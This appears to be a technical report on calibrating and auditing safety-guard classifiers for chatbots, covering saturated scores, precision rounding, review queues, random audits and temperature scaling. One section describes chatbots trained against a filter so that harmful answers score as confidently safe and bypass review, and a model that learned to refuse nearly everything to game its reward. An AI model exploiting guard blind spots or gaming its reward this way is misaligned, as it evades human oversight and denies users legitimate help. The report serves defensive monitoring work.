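These totals could in principle come from conversations on which everyone agreed, so the comparison with experts is better evidence of disagreement. A trust-and-safety expert labelled each conversation, and a pool of five experts verified the label. The expert label differed from the raters' majority vote on 34% of the conversations. The expert chose "unsafe" and the majority "safe" in 30%, and the reverse happened in 4%. A guard trained on the expert labels and a guard trained on the majority votes would therefore get opposite hard labels for about 119 of the 350 conversations. Ordinary traffic probably contains less disagreement, since these conversations were deliberately provocative and the definition of "unsafe" was broad.

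Aroyo and colleagues note that most annotation projects use only three to five raters per conversation. With so few raters, the majority vote depends partly on who happens to be chosen. If 70% of people consider a message unsafe, a majority of three randomly chosen raters will still vote "safe" 22% of the time, and a majority of five will 16% of the time. Near-identical messages can therefore enter the training data with opposite labels.

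When people label similar messages differently, a small classifier can't fit both labels and will settle on a score in between, which is about right. A guard with billions of weights may be able to memorise each example separately, which makes the data separable again and lets the log-odds grow. The guard then gives confident "safe" scores to some of the messages people disagree about and confident "unsafe" scores to other, similar ones. Shrinking the log-odds later won't reveal which of these messages were contested.

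This account fits Tasawong and colleagues' benchmark, in which guards often gave extreme scores to contested items. That doesn't prove the account, because a general-purpose model with no safety fine-tuning also often gave those items extreme scores.

### A starting model that is already overconfident

General-purpose chatbots start as base models, which learn to predict the next word of ordinary text. Companies then train them further on example requests and answers, a step called instruction tuning, and often follow it with reinforcement learning from human ratings. Several studies have found that this extra training makes the models overconfident, so a guard built from the finished chatbot may be overconfident too.

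Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, compared three base models with their instruction-tuned versions on multiple-choice tests. They measured how widely each model spread its probability over the possible answers, using an entropy that is 1 if all answers are equally likely and 0 if one answer has all the probability. These are the results on MMLU, a broad exam of academic and professional knowledge, before and after instruction tuning:

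| Model | Accuracy | Entropy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.8% → 71.7% | 0.430 → 0.131 | 4.4% → 21.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 59.6% → 59.7% | 0.680 → 0.328 | 1.2% → 22.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 64.1% → 68.4% | 0.608 → 0.457 | 0.5% → 5.9% |

Qwen and Mistral became much more certain without becoming more accurate.

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) reports the same pattern in six pairs of models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. On average, instruction tuning raised the expected calibration error on MMLU by 13.1 percentage points. Using the chat template, the fixed format that separates the user's messages from the model's, added another 2.7 points. The total effect varied by model, with the error rising from 5.7% to 10.9% for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and from 6.2% to 42.1% for the smallest Gemma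 3 model in the study.

Fine-tuning can produce this effect without reinforcement learning. *Causal Understanding by LLMs* (2025) found that calibration error rose from 13% in Pythia, a base model, to 36% in Dolly, a version of Pythia fine-tuned on instructions. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) tested how closely models could match a target distribution when choosing at random. On a scale from 0 to 1, the mismatch was 0.26 larger for the instruction-tuned Mistral than for its base model, although Mistral's developers describe its training as supervised only. The increase was 0.15 for Llama, which did go through reinforcement learning. Training a Qwen model further on trillions of tokens of code and other non-instruction text did not cause a similar increase, so the cause seems to be the instruction data and not simply more training.

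Reinforcement learning may still worsen overconfidence. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite Leng and others, who found that the reward models used in this training often give higher scores to confident answers, whether or not they are correct.

None of these studies measured the probabilities of safety labels, and Proskurina and colleagues say that safety-sensitive prompts need a separate evaluation. The closest parallel is from an unrelated field. In *Same Model, Different People*, Zhang and Chu (2026) used Qwen3-4B-Instruct to make yes-or-no predictions about people, without training it for the task. They computed its score from the logits of two label words, as most guards do. Its ranking of hospital patients by risk of readmission within 30 days was barely better than chance (AUROC 0.55), yet flagging the top 10% of patients required a cut-off of 0.99977. An instruction-tuned model can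 evidently give extreme scores on a task it can hardly do, before anyone fine-tunes it as a classifier.

Fine-tuning on safety labels may reduce the overconfidence in some cases. Hu found a higher average calibration error in general-purpose models than in guards on the same items. A guard built directly from a base model wouldn't inherit the problem. So this cause has strong support for chatbots in general but only indirect support for guards. It's also unclear whether this cause merely stretches the scale, because a model with steady accuracy still picks the right answer about as often, but its doubtful answers may not remain in the right order.

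### Rounding and ties

A guard's scores can be saturated even when its log-odds are well spread, if the software stores the scores with too little precision. Many language models run in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format. According to *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (2026), it uses 8 bits for the exponent, which sets the number's scale, and 7 for the mantissa, which holds its digits.

With 7 bits for the digits, neighbouring numbers between 0.5 and 1 are 1/256 apart. The largest number below 1 is therefore 255/256, or about 0.996. Any score above 511/512 is closer to 1 than to 255/256 and becomes exactly 1. The log-odds at that point are ln(511), or 6.2. The same calculation for two other common formats gives:

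| Format | Mantissa bits | Largest score below 1 | Score becomes exactly 1 above log-odds of |
|---|---|---|---|
| bfloat16 | 7 | 0.996 | 6.2 |
| FP16 | 10 | 0.9995 | 8.3 |
| FP32 | 23 | 0.99999994 | 17.3 |

Scores near 0 stay distinct because floating-point numbers are more closely spaced there. In bfloat16, log-odds of −10 and −10.1 give different scores, while log-odds of 10 and 20 both give exactly 1. An operator could therefore extend a review band towards 0 in small steps, but extending it towards 1 would run into a large group of tied scores.

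Yang, Jang and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Evaluation Protocol for Low-Precision Retrieval*, studied such ties in rerankers, models that score how relevant a document is to a search query. The reranker Qwen3-Reranker-0.6B applies a softmax to two logits, just as a two-label guard does. When everything ran in bfloat16, runs of documents scored exactly 1 and a longer run scored 0.99609375, with no scores in between. When the researchers converted the logits to FP32 before computing the probabilities, the top documents had scores such as 0.99948, 0.99933 and 0.99929.

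The ties had made it hard to tell how good the reranker was. Its nDCG@10, a standard measure of ranking quality, could vary by 25.6 percentage points depending on the order of the tied documents. After the conversion, it could vary by only 1.1 points.

Converting at the last step doesn't recover all the lost precision, because the logits are already in bfloat16. The converted scores that Yang and colleagues print correspond to log-odds in steps of 1/16, and some documents still share a score. In a larger test with 1,000 documents per query, the conversion raised the average number of distinct scores only from 444 to 484, while running the entire model in FP32 gave 999. The conversion helps mainly near 1, where rounding the probability loses the most information.

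Log-odds of 18 and 25 both give a probability of exactly 1 in FP32. Yang and colleagues argue that raw logits have no advantage over FP32 probabilities because different 16-bit logits always give different FP32 scores, but this is wrong for a heavily saturated guard. An operator should therefore convert the two label logits to FP32, subtract one from the other, and store the difference as log-odds. Running the final layer in FP32 as well would avoid the steps of 1/16. The original values can't be recovered from a log that contains only rounded scores, but the operator can run the guard again if the messages are still available.

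Changing the number format can also move scores across a cut-off. When Zhang and Chu ran their readmission classifier in bfloat16, 134 of 19,938 decisions changed. In FP8, an 8-bit format, 822 changed. Serving a larger model, Mistral Small 3.2, in FP8 raised the share of people above the same cut-off from 45% to 54% in a test on employment data. The serving software changed too, but most of the rise came from the switch to FP8. These weren't safety classifiers, but an operator who moves a guard to a lower-precision format should still check the size of the middle band again before relying on the old cut-offs.

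### Chatbots that learn to avoid the middle

The middle band can also empty because the messages change. Companies can train a chatbot with its filter in mind, and Ball and Haupt (2026), in *Don't Walk the Line*, propose doing this in a way that keeps answers away from the filter's cut-off. If t is the probability of "unsafe" that the filter gives to an answer, and u is a separate rating of how useful the answer is, the chatbot's reward during training is

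reward = u + |t − 0.5|

The second term is zero for an answer scored exactly in the middle and reaches 0.5 at either end. Ball and Haupt justify it by arguing that showing an answer and blocking it are equally good at the best cut-off, so the filter's decision is worth least there and becomes more valuable the further a score is from the cut-off.

The argument assumes that the filter can only allow or block, but in a system with reviewers, the cases with middle scores are the ones people can help with. The argument also assumes that a higher score means a higher chance of harm.

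Ball and Haupt tested the method on four chatbots, with Llama Guard 2 as the filter. After training, another language model rated the answers that passed the filter, and blocked answers counted as harmless but unhelpful. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, average harmfulness fell from 0.19 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 3, and helpfulness stayed about the same. When the reward was |t − 0.5| alone, the smallest model learned to refuse nearly everything, since a refusal is an easy way to get a confident "safe". Its helpfulness on harmless prompts fell from 3.14 to 1.24 on a scale from 1 to 4.

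The researchers measured harm and helpfulness, not the distribution of the filter's scores, so the emptier middle band is inferred from the reward. If the answers have become clearly safe, they don't need review. But a harmful answer earns the same high reward if the filter scores it as clearly safe, and Ball and Haupt acknowledge that training could make such answers more common. Some harmful answers that would have gone to review would then be scored as clearly safe, and rescaling the scores wouldn't return them to review.

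Moving answers towards the unsafe end is risky too. One variant of the method rewarded answers to harmful prompts for scoring as more unsafe, on the theory that the filter would catch them more easily. With the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, the filter blocked 305 answers instead of 33, but average harmfulness still rose from 0.14 to 0.27 because the filter missed some of them.

More conventional training has the opposite effect, according to Ball and Haupt. If a chatbot's reward depends only on getting past the filter, its answers tend to score just on the safe side of the cut-off. An operator might then see more answers in the middle band even though the guard hasn't changed. Both effects matter only for guards that check answers, since users write the prompts.

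### Telling a stretched scale from lost information

Suppose three messages ought to score 0.62, 0.82 and 0.95, which correspond to log-odds of 0.5, 1.5 and 3. A guard that multiplies all log-odds by 8 produces 4, 12 and 24, which a dashboard shows as 0.982, 1.000 and 1.000. The operator can divide the log-odds by 8 to recover the right scores. But suppose the guard has learned from a majority vote to give the first message log-odds of 24 as well. Dividing by 8 then gives it a score of 0.95, the same as the third, clearly unsafe message, and no other divisor would separate the two.

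*PIDS-Bench* (2026), a test of detectors for prompt injection, reports both problems in the same classifiers. The researchers fine-tuned two small language models, DeBERTa-v3 and DistilBERT, and found both overconfident. Temperature scaling, which divides the log-odds by a constant fitted on separate data, roughly halved the calibration error, so a good part of that error came from a stretched scale. But the false-alarm rates on harmless inputs chosen to be difficult did not change, at 38% for DeBERTa and 47% for DistilBERT.

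*PIDS-Bench* acknowledges that that result was inevitable, because dividing log-odds by a positive number can't move them across zero. The result still helps locate the fault, which is that the detectors had placed many harmless inputs on the wrong side of the boundary, even though their overall AUROC was about 0.998.

Liu and colleagues found a more basic problem in the Llama Guard family. They took 100 safe and 100 unsafe prompts, replaced the chatbot's response to each with a single space, and had the guards classify the response. A blank response is harmless whatever the prompt was, but Llama Guard 3 gave "safe" an average probability of 62.9% after the safe prompts and only 16.4% after the unsafe ones. It was largely classifying the prompt instead of the response. Dividing its log-odds by a positive constant would not change any of these verdicts.

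## Does sending the least certain items to reviewers catch the mistakes?

On balanced benchmarks, reviewing the less confident half of a model's decisions catches between 60% and 85% of its mistakes. But no large service can review half its messages, and a queue of realistic size catches far fewer mistakes. The queue also leaves out the mistakes the classifier makes with high confidence, so operators have to look for those separately.

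### Risk-coverage curves

In selective prediction, a classifier decides only the cases where its confidence is high, and the rest go to reviewers. To test how well this works, researchers sort the classifier's decisions by confidence and compute the error rate among the most confident 10%, the most confident 20%, and so on up to 100%. They then plot these error rates (selective risk) against the share of decisions left to the classifier (coverage) to get a risk-coverage curve. The curve always ends at the overall error rate. It starts low and rises if confidence is informative, but is flat if confidence is unrelated to correctness.

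Here is an invented classifier that makes 1,000 decisions and gets 100 of them wrong:

| Coverage | Decisions reviewed | Mistakes reviewers find | Mistakes left | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 100 | 10.0% |
| 90% | 100 | 40 | 60 | 6.7% |
| 80% | 200 | 60 | 40 | 5.0% |
| 50% | 500 | 85 | 15 | 3.0% |

The first 100 reviews find 40 mistakes, while the last 300 find only 25. Papers usually report the selective risk, but an operator also wants to know what share of the mistakes the reviewers see:

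share caught = 1 − coverage × (selective risk / overall error rate)

At half coverage this is 1 − 0.5 × (3/10), or 85%. Choosing half the decisions at random would catch 50%.

### What reviewing half the items achieves

Hu also measured selective risk for the six general-purpose models in *Safety-Flag*. The last column applies the formula above to Hu's figures.

| Model | Error rate, no review | After reviewing 20% | After reviewing 50% | Mistakes caught at 50% |
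|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 13.6% | 7.3% | 4.4% | 84% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 17.3% | 12.6% | 8.4% | 76% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.5% | 13.7% | 8.4% | 80% |
| Mistral-7B | 25.5% | 20.9% | 12.0% | 76% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 32.2% | 29.0% | 24.7% | 62% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.4% | 43.3% | 33.2% | 64% |

OLMo gained least, although its expected calibration error (ECE) of 12.7% was practically tied for the lowest of the six. One reason is that a low ECE requires only that confidence match accuracy on average. OLMo was right 68% of the time, so its average confidence can't have been above 81%. Qwen2.5-7B had a worse ECE, 19.5%, and its average confidence was probably close to 99%. But it was slightly less confident on the items it got wrong, and even a small difference is enough to sort items for review.

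OLMo's pooled figure also obscures a serious failure on BeaverTails, a benchmark of prompts with chatbot responses, where the model missed 94% of the harmful items. It was wrong about half the time there, and its ECE of 44.6% suggests an average confidence of around 94%. Pooling all seven benchmarks mixed these items with others on which OLMo was right more often, so the gaps between confidence and accuracy partly cancelled. Its seven separate ECEs average 17.2%, well above the pooled figure, whereas for the other models the two differ by half a percentage point or less.

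Many of those confident misses probably stayed in the half that nobody reviewed. When Hu instead selected the less confident half of each benchmark separately for review, OLMo's remaining error rate fell to 19.3%. An operator with several kinds of traffic may therefore do better with a separate cut-off for each.

Hu reported the four guards' average selective risk over all levels of coverage on six of the benchmarks. If confidence were useless, this average would equal the overall error rate. For Llama Guard 3 it was 9.4%, against an overall error rate of about 20%, and the Aegis guard did about as well. WildGuard's was 6.9% against 12%, and ShieldGemma's was 17.4% against 27%. Although many of Llama Guard 3's scores are close to 0 or 1, their order is evidently still informative. ShieldGemma missed half of the harmful items, mostly because its policy covers only four kinds of harm. Sorting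 by confidence is unlikely to help much with harms that a guard's policy leaves out.

ResponseGuard, which Na trained without written reasoning, gained about as much from review as the best of Hu's models. Sending the less confident half of cases to reviewers lowered the error rate from 17.2% on all cases to 5.5% on the remaining half, so the reviewed half contained 84% of the mistakes. The error rate fell from 15.3% to 4.1% on text and from 20.1% to 8.4% on images. Na didn't run the same test on GuardReasoner-VL, whose scores are nearly all at 0 or 1. An operator who sorted its cases by score would have to choose most of the half for review arbitrarily from tied items.

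### Using more than one signal

The idea of reviewing uncertain cases is older than guard models. Kivlichan, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation*, trained toxicity classifiers on Wikipedia discussions and then tested them on comments from news sites, about 2.5% of which were toxic. They defined review efficiency as the share of reviewed comments that the model would have got wrong. If the reviewers are always right,

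combined accuracy = model accuracy + share reviewed × review efficiency

The researchers compared two ways to choose comments for human review, with queues of 0.1% to 20% of the comments. One took the comments with the highest toxicity scores, which was common practice, and the other took those with scores nearest 0.5. The model and reviewers together performed better when reviewers got the uncertain comments, and this choice raised review efficiency by more than 30 percentage points in some settings. With large queues, however, reviewers found more mistakes per review when they got the comments with the highest toxicity scores. False alarms outnumbered misses, so many of the mistakes were among the comments the model had flagged.

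Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Performance Predictors*, train a second model to predict when the first is wrong. A general-purpose language model first classifies a post by writing a single digit: 0 for "no", 1 for "yes", 2 if there is too little evidence, and 3 if the rules don't settle the case. The system records several signals:

- the probabilities of the digits, how evenly they are spread, and the gap between the top two
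- the confidence that the model states when asked
- whether the model chose 2 or 3

A ridge regression (a linear model with a penalty on large weights) uses these signals to estimate the probability that the verdict is correct, and posts with a probability below a cut-off go to a person. The researchers suggest sending posts that lack evidence to senior reviewers and using posts that the rules don't settle to improve the rules.

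The method was tested on a set of texts published by OpenAI, with about 900 verdicts in the test portion, 150 of them wrong. For GPT-4o-mini, the best single signal sent 331 verdicts to review, and the learned model sent 148. The published scores imply that each queue contained somewhat more than 100 of the 150 mistakes, so the learned model caught nearly as many while sending less than half as many verdicts to review.

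The reported savings are less convincing. The paper reports that the cost for GPT-4o-mini fell by 71%, from $132 to $38, but its formula counts the savings from review twice. It charges for mistakes only when they get through, then also subtracts the cost of those that reviewers catch. The study assumes that a review costs 64% as much as a mistake, so a queue saves money only if more than 64% of its items are mistakes. The learned queue is just above that threshold and saves a few percent compared with no review. The queue of 331 costs far more than it saves.

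The improvement also depended on which LLM gave the verdicts. With GPT-4o, the learned model was barely better than the best single signal at ranking mistakes below correct verdicts (AUROC 90.6% against 90.5%), so its smaller queue came mainly from a stricter cut-off. On a harder set of 1,500 short videos in twelve languages, GPT-4o-mini's queue shrank from 107 to 80, but two Qwen models and a Llama model gained almost nothing.

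Bachar and colleagues didn't test dedicated guards, whose harm categories didn't match their own. The method might help with a saturated guard because other signals may still vary when the score doesn't. But on the text data, removing the token probabilities usually hurt performance the most, and those are the signals that saturation weakens.

### What a queue of 1% contains

On a service with a million messages a day, reviewing half of them means 500,000 reviews a day. Even the 20% queue in Hu's table would mean 200,000. Benchmarks contain a much higher share of harmful material than live traffic does. About half of Hu's items are harmful, while Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, give the example of a Facebook report in which 2 posts in 1,000 contained hate speech.

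Suppose that 2 in 1,000 messages are unsafe, or 2,000 a day, and that reviewers get 1% of all traffic. Suppose also that the band is a good one and contains a quarter of all unsafe messages:

- Messages in the band: 1% × 1,000,000 = 10,000
- Unsafe messages among them: 25% × 2,000 = 500
- Harmless messages among them: 10,000 − 500 = 9,500

Reviewers read 19 harmless messages for every unsafe one. Reading the same number of messages at random would turn up only 20 unsafe ones, so the queue is still 25 times better. At a minute per message, the queue takes 167 hours, or 21 eight-hour shifts. If reviewers wrongly block 2% of the harmless messages they read, they add 190 false alarms while stopping 500 unsafe messages. The other 1,500 unsafe messages are outside the band, so the guard's output alone determines what happens to them.

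The low base rate also changes what a score means. Suppose a guard is well calibrated on a benchmark that is half harmful, and that live traffic differs only in its mix of safe and unsafe messages. If π is the share of live messages that are unsafe, then

live odds = benchmark odds × π / (1 − π)

With π = 0.002, the odds shrink by a factor of 499. A score of 0.5 then means a 1-in-500 chance that the message is unsafe, the same as for a message picked at random. An operator who sends scores from 0.3 to 0.7 to review would get messages whose chance of being unsafe is between about 1 in 1,200 and 1 in 200, so the queue would be little better than a random sample.

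Messages that are actually as likely to be unsafe as safe have benchmark odds of 499, which correspond to a score of 0.998 and log-odds of 6.2. This score is just below the point where bfloat16 rounds to exactly 1, so a useful review band for live traffic may fall where a saturated guard's scores are hardest to tell apart.

The base rate of harmful content can reverse the models' ranking. OLMo did badly in Hu's review test, but it had the lowest expected loss of the six when at most 5% of content was harmful and both kinds of mistake were weighted equally. It raised false alarms on 9.8% of harmless items, compared with 18.6% for Qwen2.5-32B, and on mostly harmless traffic nearly all mistakes are false alarms. A risk-coverage curve from a balanced benchmark is therefore a poor guide to which model to deploy, unless the operator reweights it to match live traffic.

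### Letting a stronger model read the queue

A model can read a much larger queue than people can. Anthropic ran the system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* on a month of live traffic in a shadow trial, where its verdicts didn't affect users. The first stage, which uses little compute, escalated about 5.5% of the traffic to a stronger classifier, and the system would have refused 0.05% of the traffic. Roughly 1 in 110 escalated exchanges would have ended in a refusal. At a million exchanges a day, the first stage would escalate 55,000 daily, and people would need more than 900 hours to review each day's escalations at a minute each.

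In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tested sending only the cases with middling scores to a second model. A probe of the chatbot's internal activity was used to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Very high or very low probe scores settled a case, and the rest went to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The error measure counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a miss. This weighted error was 2.64% for the probe alone and 2.04% for Gemini alone, and passing about 8% of cases to Gemini gave a lower error than either. Passing on many more raised the error again. The error bars overlap for most of these settings, so the exact best share is uncertain.

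Adding a weaker model can improve on the stronger model alone. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, also saw this effect in earlier work at Anthropic and attributed it to the two models making different mistakes. A first stage can clear harmless messages that the stronger model would have flagged. In their tests, a lightweight first stage cut the compute needed for classification more than tenfold without much loss of performance. They also warn that if the first stage confidently classifies a harmful prompt as safe, the prompt never reaches the stronger model.

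### The mistakes that never reach the queue

The same problem affects reviewers' labels. Operators use these labels to measure and retrain a guard, but reviewers label only the messages in the uncertain band. The labels therefore can't show how many unsafe messages scored near 0 or how many harmless ones scored near 1.

Suppose a guard makes 4,000 mistakes a day, 1,000 in the band and 3,000 at the confident ends. An update then moves 600 of the band's mistakes to the ends without correcting any. Reviewers now find 400 mistakes a day instead of 1,000, which the operator's dashboard shows as a 60% improvement, but the number that reach users has risen from 3,000 to 3,600. Operators who judge a guard only by its review queue will mistake this increase in saturation for progress.

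Retraining on these labels may help with confident mistakes that resemble the ones in the band, but reviewers can't tell from the queue whether it has.

Appeals provide some evidence from outside the band. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (2026) argues that successful appeals are nearly useless for estimating how many mistakes a platform makes, because the people who appeal aren't typical, but that they do provide a lower bound. If 300 appeals succeed, at least 300 removals were wrong by the platform's own standards. A similar bound is much harder to get for misses, because someone who wanted a harmful answer and received one has no reason to report it.

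### Random audits of the confident ends

The direct way to find confident mistakes is to have people read a random sample of the messages that the guard decided alone. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026) reports a similar check on the social network Bluesky. Researchers labelled 1,000 random posts and judged 27 unsafe. The moderation service had labelled only 6 of the 27, a recall of 22%, though all 6 labels were correct. All 6 came from automated tools, since human moderators usually see only posts that someone has reported or a system has surfaced. With only 27 unsafe posts, the 95% confidence interval for recall runs from about 9% to 42%, but even the upper end would mean that the service misses more than half of unsafe posts.

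Finding rarer mistakes takes much larger samples. If a share p of the messages in a pile are misses, the chance of finding none in n random messages is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives n ≈ 3/p, so an operator needs about 3,000 messages to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one miss when the rate is 1 in 1,000. To measure the rate with a 95% margin of error within 20% of its true value, the operator needs far more messages, about (1.96/0.2)² / p, or 96/p.

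| Rate of misses | Sample to find at least one | Sample to measure the rate within 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 9,600 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 96,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 960,000 |

A team that sets aside 500 reviews a day for an audit would reach 3,000 in six days and 96,000 in a little over six months. The team could detect a large failure fairly soon, but it couldn't track small changes from week to week. Blocked messages are easier to audit because there are fewer of them and mistakes are usually more common among them. If 20% of blocked messages are harmless, a sample of 100 is enough to estimate that share to within about 8 percentage points.

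Wei and colleagues show how to estimate a classifier's misses with less work. They wanted to give platforms a practical way to report recall under the European Union's Digital Services Act, which requires "indicators of the accuracy" of automated moderation. In their method, stratified sampling, the operator groups messages by classifier score, samples the suspicious groups more heavily, and weights each group's results by its size to keep the estimate unbiased.

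Suppose a guard has passed 990,000 messages as safe, including 1,000 misses. The 50,000 messages with the highest log-odds contain 800 of the misses, and the other 940,000 contain 200. A simple random sample of 3,000 messages would estimate the number of misses with a standard error of about 570. Sampling 1,500 messages from each group instead would reduce the standard error to about 390. A simple random sample would need more than 6,500 messages to match that.

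Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the large group, where the sample will usually contain no misses. The method also needs a score that separates the groups. If a guard gives all 990,000 messages the same score, the operator has to recover the log-odds or use another classifier to divide them.

Auditors' mistakes matter more as misses become rarer. In a random sample of 3,000 messages with three real misses, auditors who wrongly call 0.5% of harmless messages unsafe would add about 15 false ones. A second person should therefore check every message an auditor marks as a miss, which takes little work because there would be fewer than 20.

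## Does temperature scaling restore the middle band?

Temperature scaling divides a guard's log-odds by a constant, which spreads the scores out again. It can fill an almost empty band between 0.2 and 0.8, and it usually improves calibration a great deal. But an operator could select the messages that land in that band by moving the cut-offs on the raw score instead, so the method doesn't help reviewers find more mistakes.

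### Fitting one number

Guo and colleagues proposed the method for neural networks in general. The operator collects labelled messages that played no part in training, runs the guard on them, and divides all the logits by the same number T, the temperature. With two labels, only the gap z between the logits matters, so

new score = σ(z/T)

A temperature above 1 pulls scores towards 0.5, and one below 1 pushes them towards 0 or 1. The operator chooses the temperature that gives the lowest average log loss on the labelled messages.

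Suppose a guard labels 100 messages, always with log-odds of 10 in favour of the label it chooses, and gets 90 right. Its average loss is 1.00, nearly all of it from the 10 mistakes. Temperature scaling divides the log-odds by a constant T. The loss is lowest when the confidence equals the accuracy, so σ(10/T) = 0.9 and T = 10/ln 9, or 4.55. The average loss is then 0.33, and the guard is perfectly calibrated on these messages. But all 100 labels still have the same confidence, so a reviewer can't use it to tell which 10 are wrong.

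Fitting T is usually easy. Mattei and Loureiro (2026) show in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that the loss is a convex function of 1/T, so the software can't get stuck in a false minimum. But if the guard makes no mistakes on the calibration set, the loss keeps falling as T approaches 0, and the fit makes the scores more extreme. A guard that is right 99.6% of the time has a 45% chance of labelling 200 random messages without a mistake. Mattei and Loureiro suggest not letting T fall below 1.

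### Why the order doesn't change

If two messages have log-odds z₁ < z₂, then z₁/T < z₂/T because T is positive. Since σ is increasing, the new scores are in the same order as the old ones. If z₁ = z₂, the new scores are equal too.

Dividing by T also preserves the sign of z, so no decision at the 0.5 cut-off changes. Confidence depends only on the size of z/T, so the order from least to most confident stays the same. An operator who reviews the least confident 1% of messages gets the same messages at any temperature. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (Shen, 2026) proves more generally that any strictly increasing rescaling of confidence leaves the risk-coverage curve unchanged.

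The proof applies only to guards with exactly two labels. In a guard with three, such as Hassan and Hossain's, changing the temperature can change which of two messages gets the higher confidence score.

### A band from 0.2 to 0.8

Temperature scaling has a simple effect on odds, the ratio p/(1 − p). Since log-odds shrink by a factor of T,

raw odds = (new odds)^T

Suppose the best temperature is 5 and the operator reviews everything between 0.2 and 0.8 on the new scale. A new score of 0.8 means odds of 4 to 1, so the raw odds were 4⁵, or 1,024 to 1, which is a raw score of about 0.999. By symmetry, a new score of 0.2 corresponds to a raw score of about 0.001. The review band therefore holds the same messages as a band from about 0.001 to 0.999 on the raw scale.

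| New score | Raw odds | Raw score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 7.6 to 1 | 0.884 |
| 0.7 | 69 to 1 | 0.986 |
| 0.8 | 1,024 to 1 | 0.9990 |
| 0.9 | 59,049 to 1 | 0.99998 |

In the first section's invented example, the saturated classifier scored 1,800 messages between 0.001 and 0.999. A temperature of 5 would move most of those scores to between 0.2 and 0.8. This would look impressive on a dashboard, but the operator had already reached the same messages by widening the band on the raw score, and those messages would still contain the same 300 mistakes.

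Temperature scaling also can't separate scores that rounding has merged. Mattei and Loureiro note that an operator without the logits can raise p and 1 − p to the power 1/T and rescale them to sum to one, which gives the same result as dividing the logits by T. But a stored score of exactly 1 stays at 1 at any temperature. If the scores were saved in bfloat16, the largest value below 1 is 0.996, which a temperature of 5 turns into 0.75. Scores that were rounded to 1 stay there, so the new middle band has no scores above 0.75. *ConformalGuard* (2026) makes a similar point about general-purpose models whose scores take only a few distinct values, since rescaling can't add more.

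### What a probability is good for

If temperature scaling calibrates the scores, each cut-off corresponds to a probability that the content is unsafe. An operator can then set the middle band by weighing the consequences of each decision instead of guessing.

Without reviewers, blocking is cheaper than allowing when p × (cost of a miss) is greater than (1 − p) × (cost of a false alarm). The best cut-off is therefore

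cost of a false alarm / (cost of a miss + cost of a false alarm)

which is the rule in *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026). The same reasoning extends to three outcomes. Suppose a miss costs $50, a false alarm $5 and a review $0.50, and reviewers are always right. Reviewing a message is cheaper than allowing it if p × 50 > 0.5, so the lower cut-off is 0.01. Reviewing is cheaper than blocking if (1 − p) × 5 > 0.5, so the upper cut-off is 0.90.

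With a temperature of 5, the equivalent raw cut-offs are about one in ten billion and 0.99998, which no operator would arrive at by looking at raw scores.

The calculation works only if the probabilities are accurate for live traffic. A temperature fitted on a benchmark where half the messages are harmful doesn't correct for live traffic where 2 in 1,000 are. The cost rule also doesn't account for the number of reviewers, so the band it gives may contain far more messages than they can read. *UniGuard* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) warns that correct decisions with too little confidence flood the review queue. An operator can cause this by rescaling the scores but keeping the old cut-offs.

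Whether calibration changes any decisions depends on how the operator sets the cut-offs. *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations* (2026) compares two rules for accepting a model's answers, using Platt scaling, a method similar to temperature scaling. Under the first rule, which set the cut-off to accept 80% of undisturbed inputs, calibration changed no decision in any of 88 combinations of model and data source. Under the second, which accepted every answer with a confidence of at least 0.9, calibration lowered the error rate among accepted answers from 7.9% to 5.4% on one source. Raising the cut-off on the uncalibrated confidence would have had the same effect.

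*Proactive Routing to Interpretable Surrogates with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (2026) reports a similar result for a system that sends suitable inputs to a simpler model, using a cut-off set to respect an error limit. At one setting, temperature scaling reduced the average calibration error across 35 datasets from 21.5% to 7.7%, but the average share of inputs the system could safely route stayed at 24.3%. The paper concludes that poor ranking was the main obstacle.

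### Results on safety classifiers

Hu fitted a temperature to each of the six general-purpose models in *Safety-Flag*. Each fit used a random half of the items from all seven benchmarks, and Hu measured the expected calibration error (ECE) on the other half. The table gives averages over 20 such splits. The last column shows the odds formula applied to Hu's temperatures.

| Model | Best temperature | ECE before | ECE after | Raw score that becomes 0.8 |
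|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 2.7 | 12.5% | 4.8% | 0.977 |
| Mistral-7B | 5.7 | 19.8% | 3.5% | 0.9996 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 5.9 | 12.5% | 3.8% | 0.9997 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.2 | 16.9% | 3.7% | 0.9998 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.1 | 19.4% | 5.1% | 0.99999 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.0 | 36.8% | 11.8% | 0.999996 |

Temperature scaling reduced the calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. For Qwen2.5-7B, a raw score of 0.99999 corresponded to a calibrated score of about 0.8. However, the coverage-risk curves did not change.

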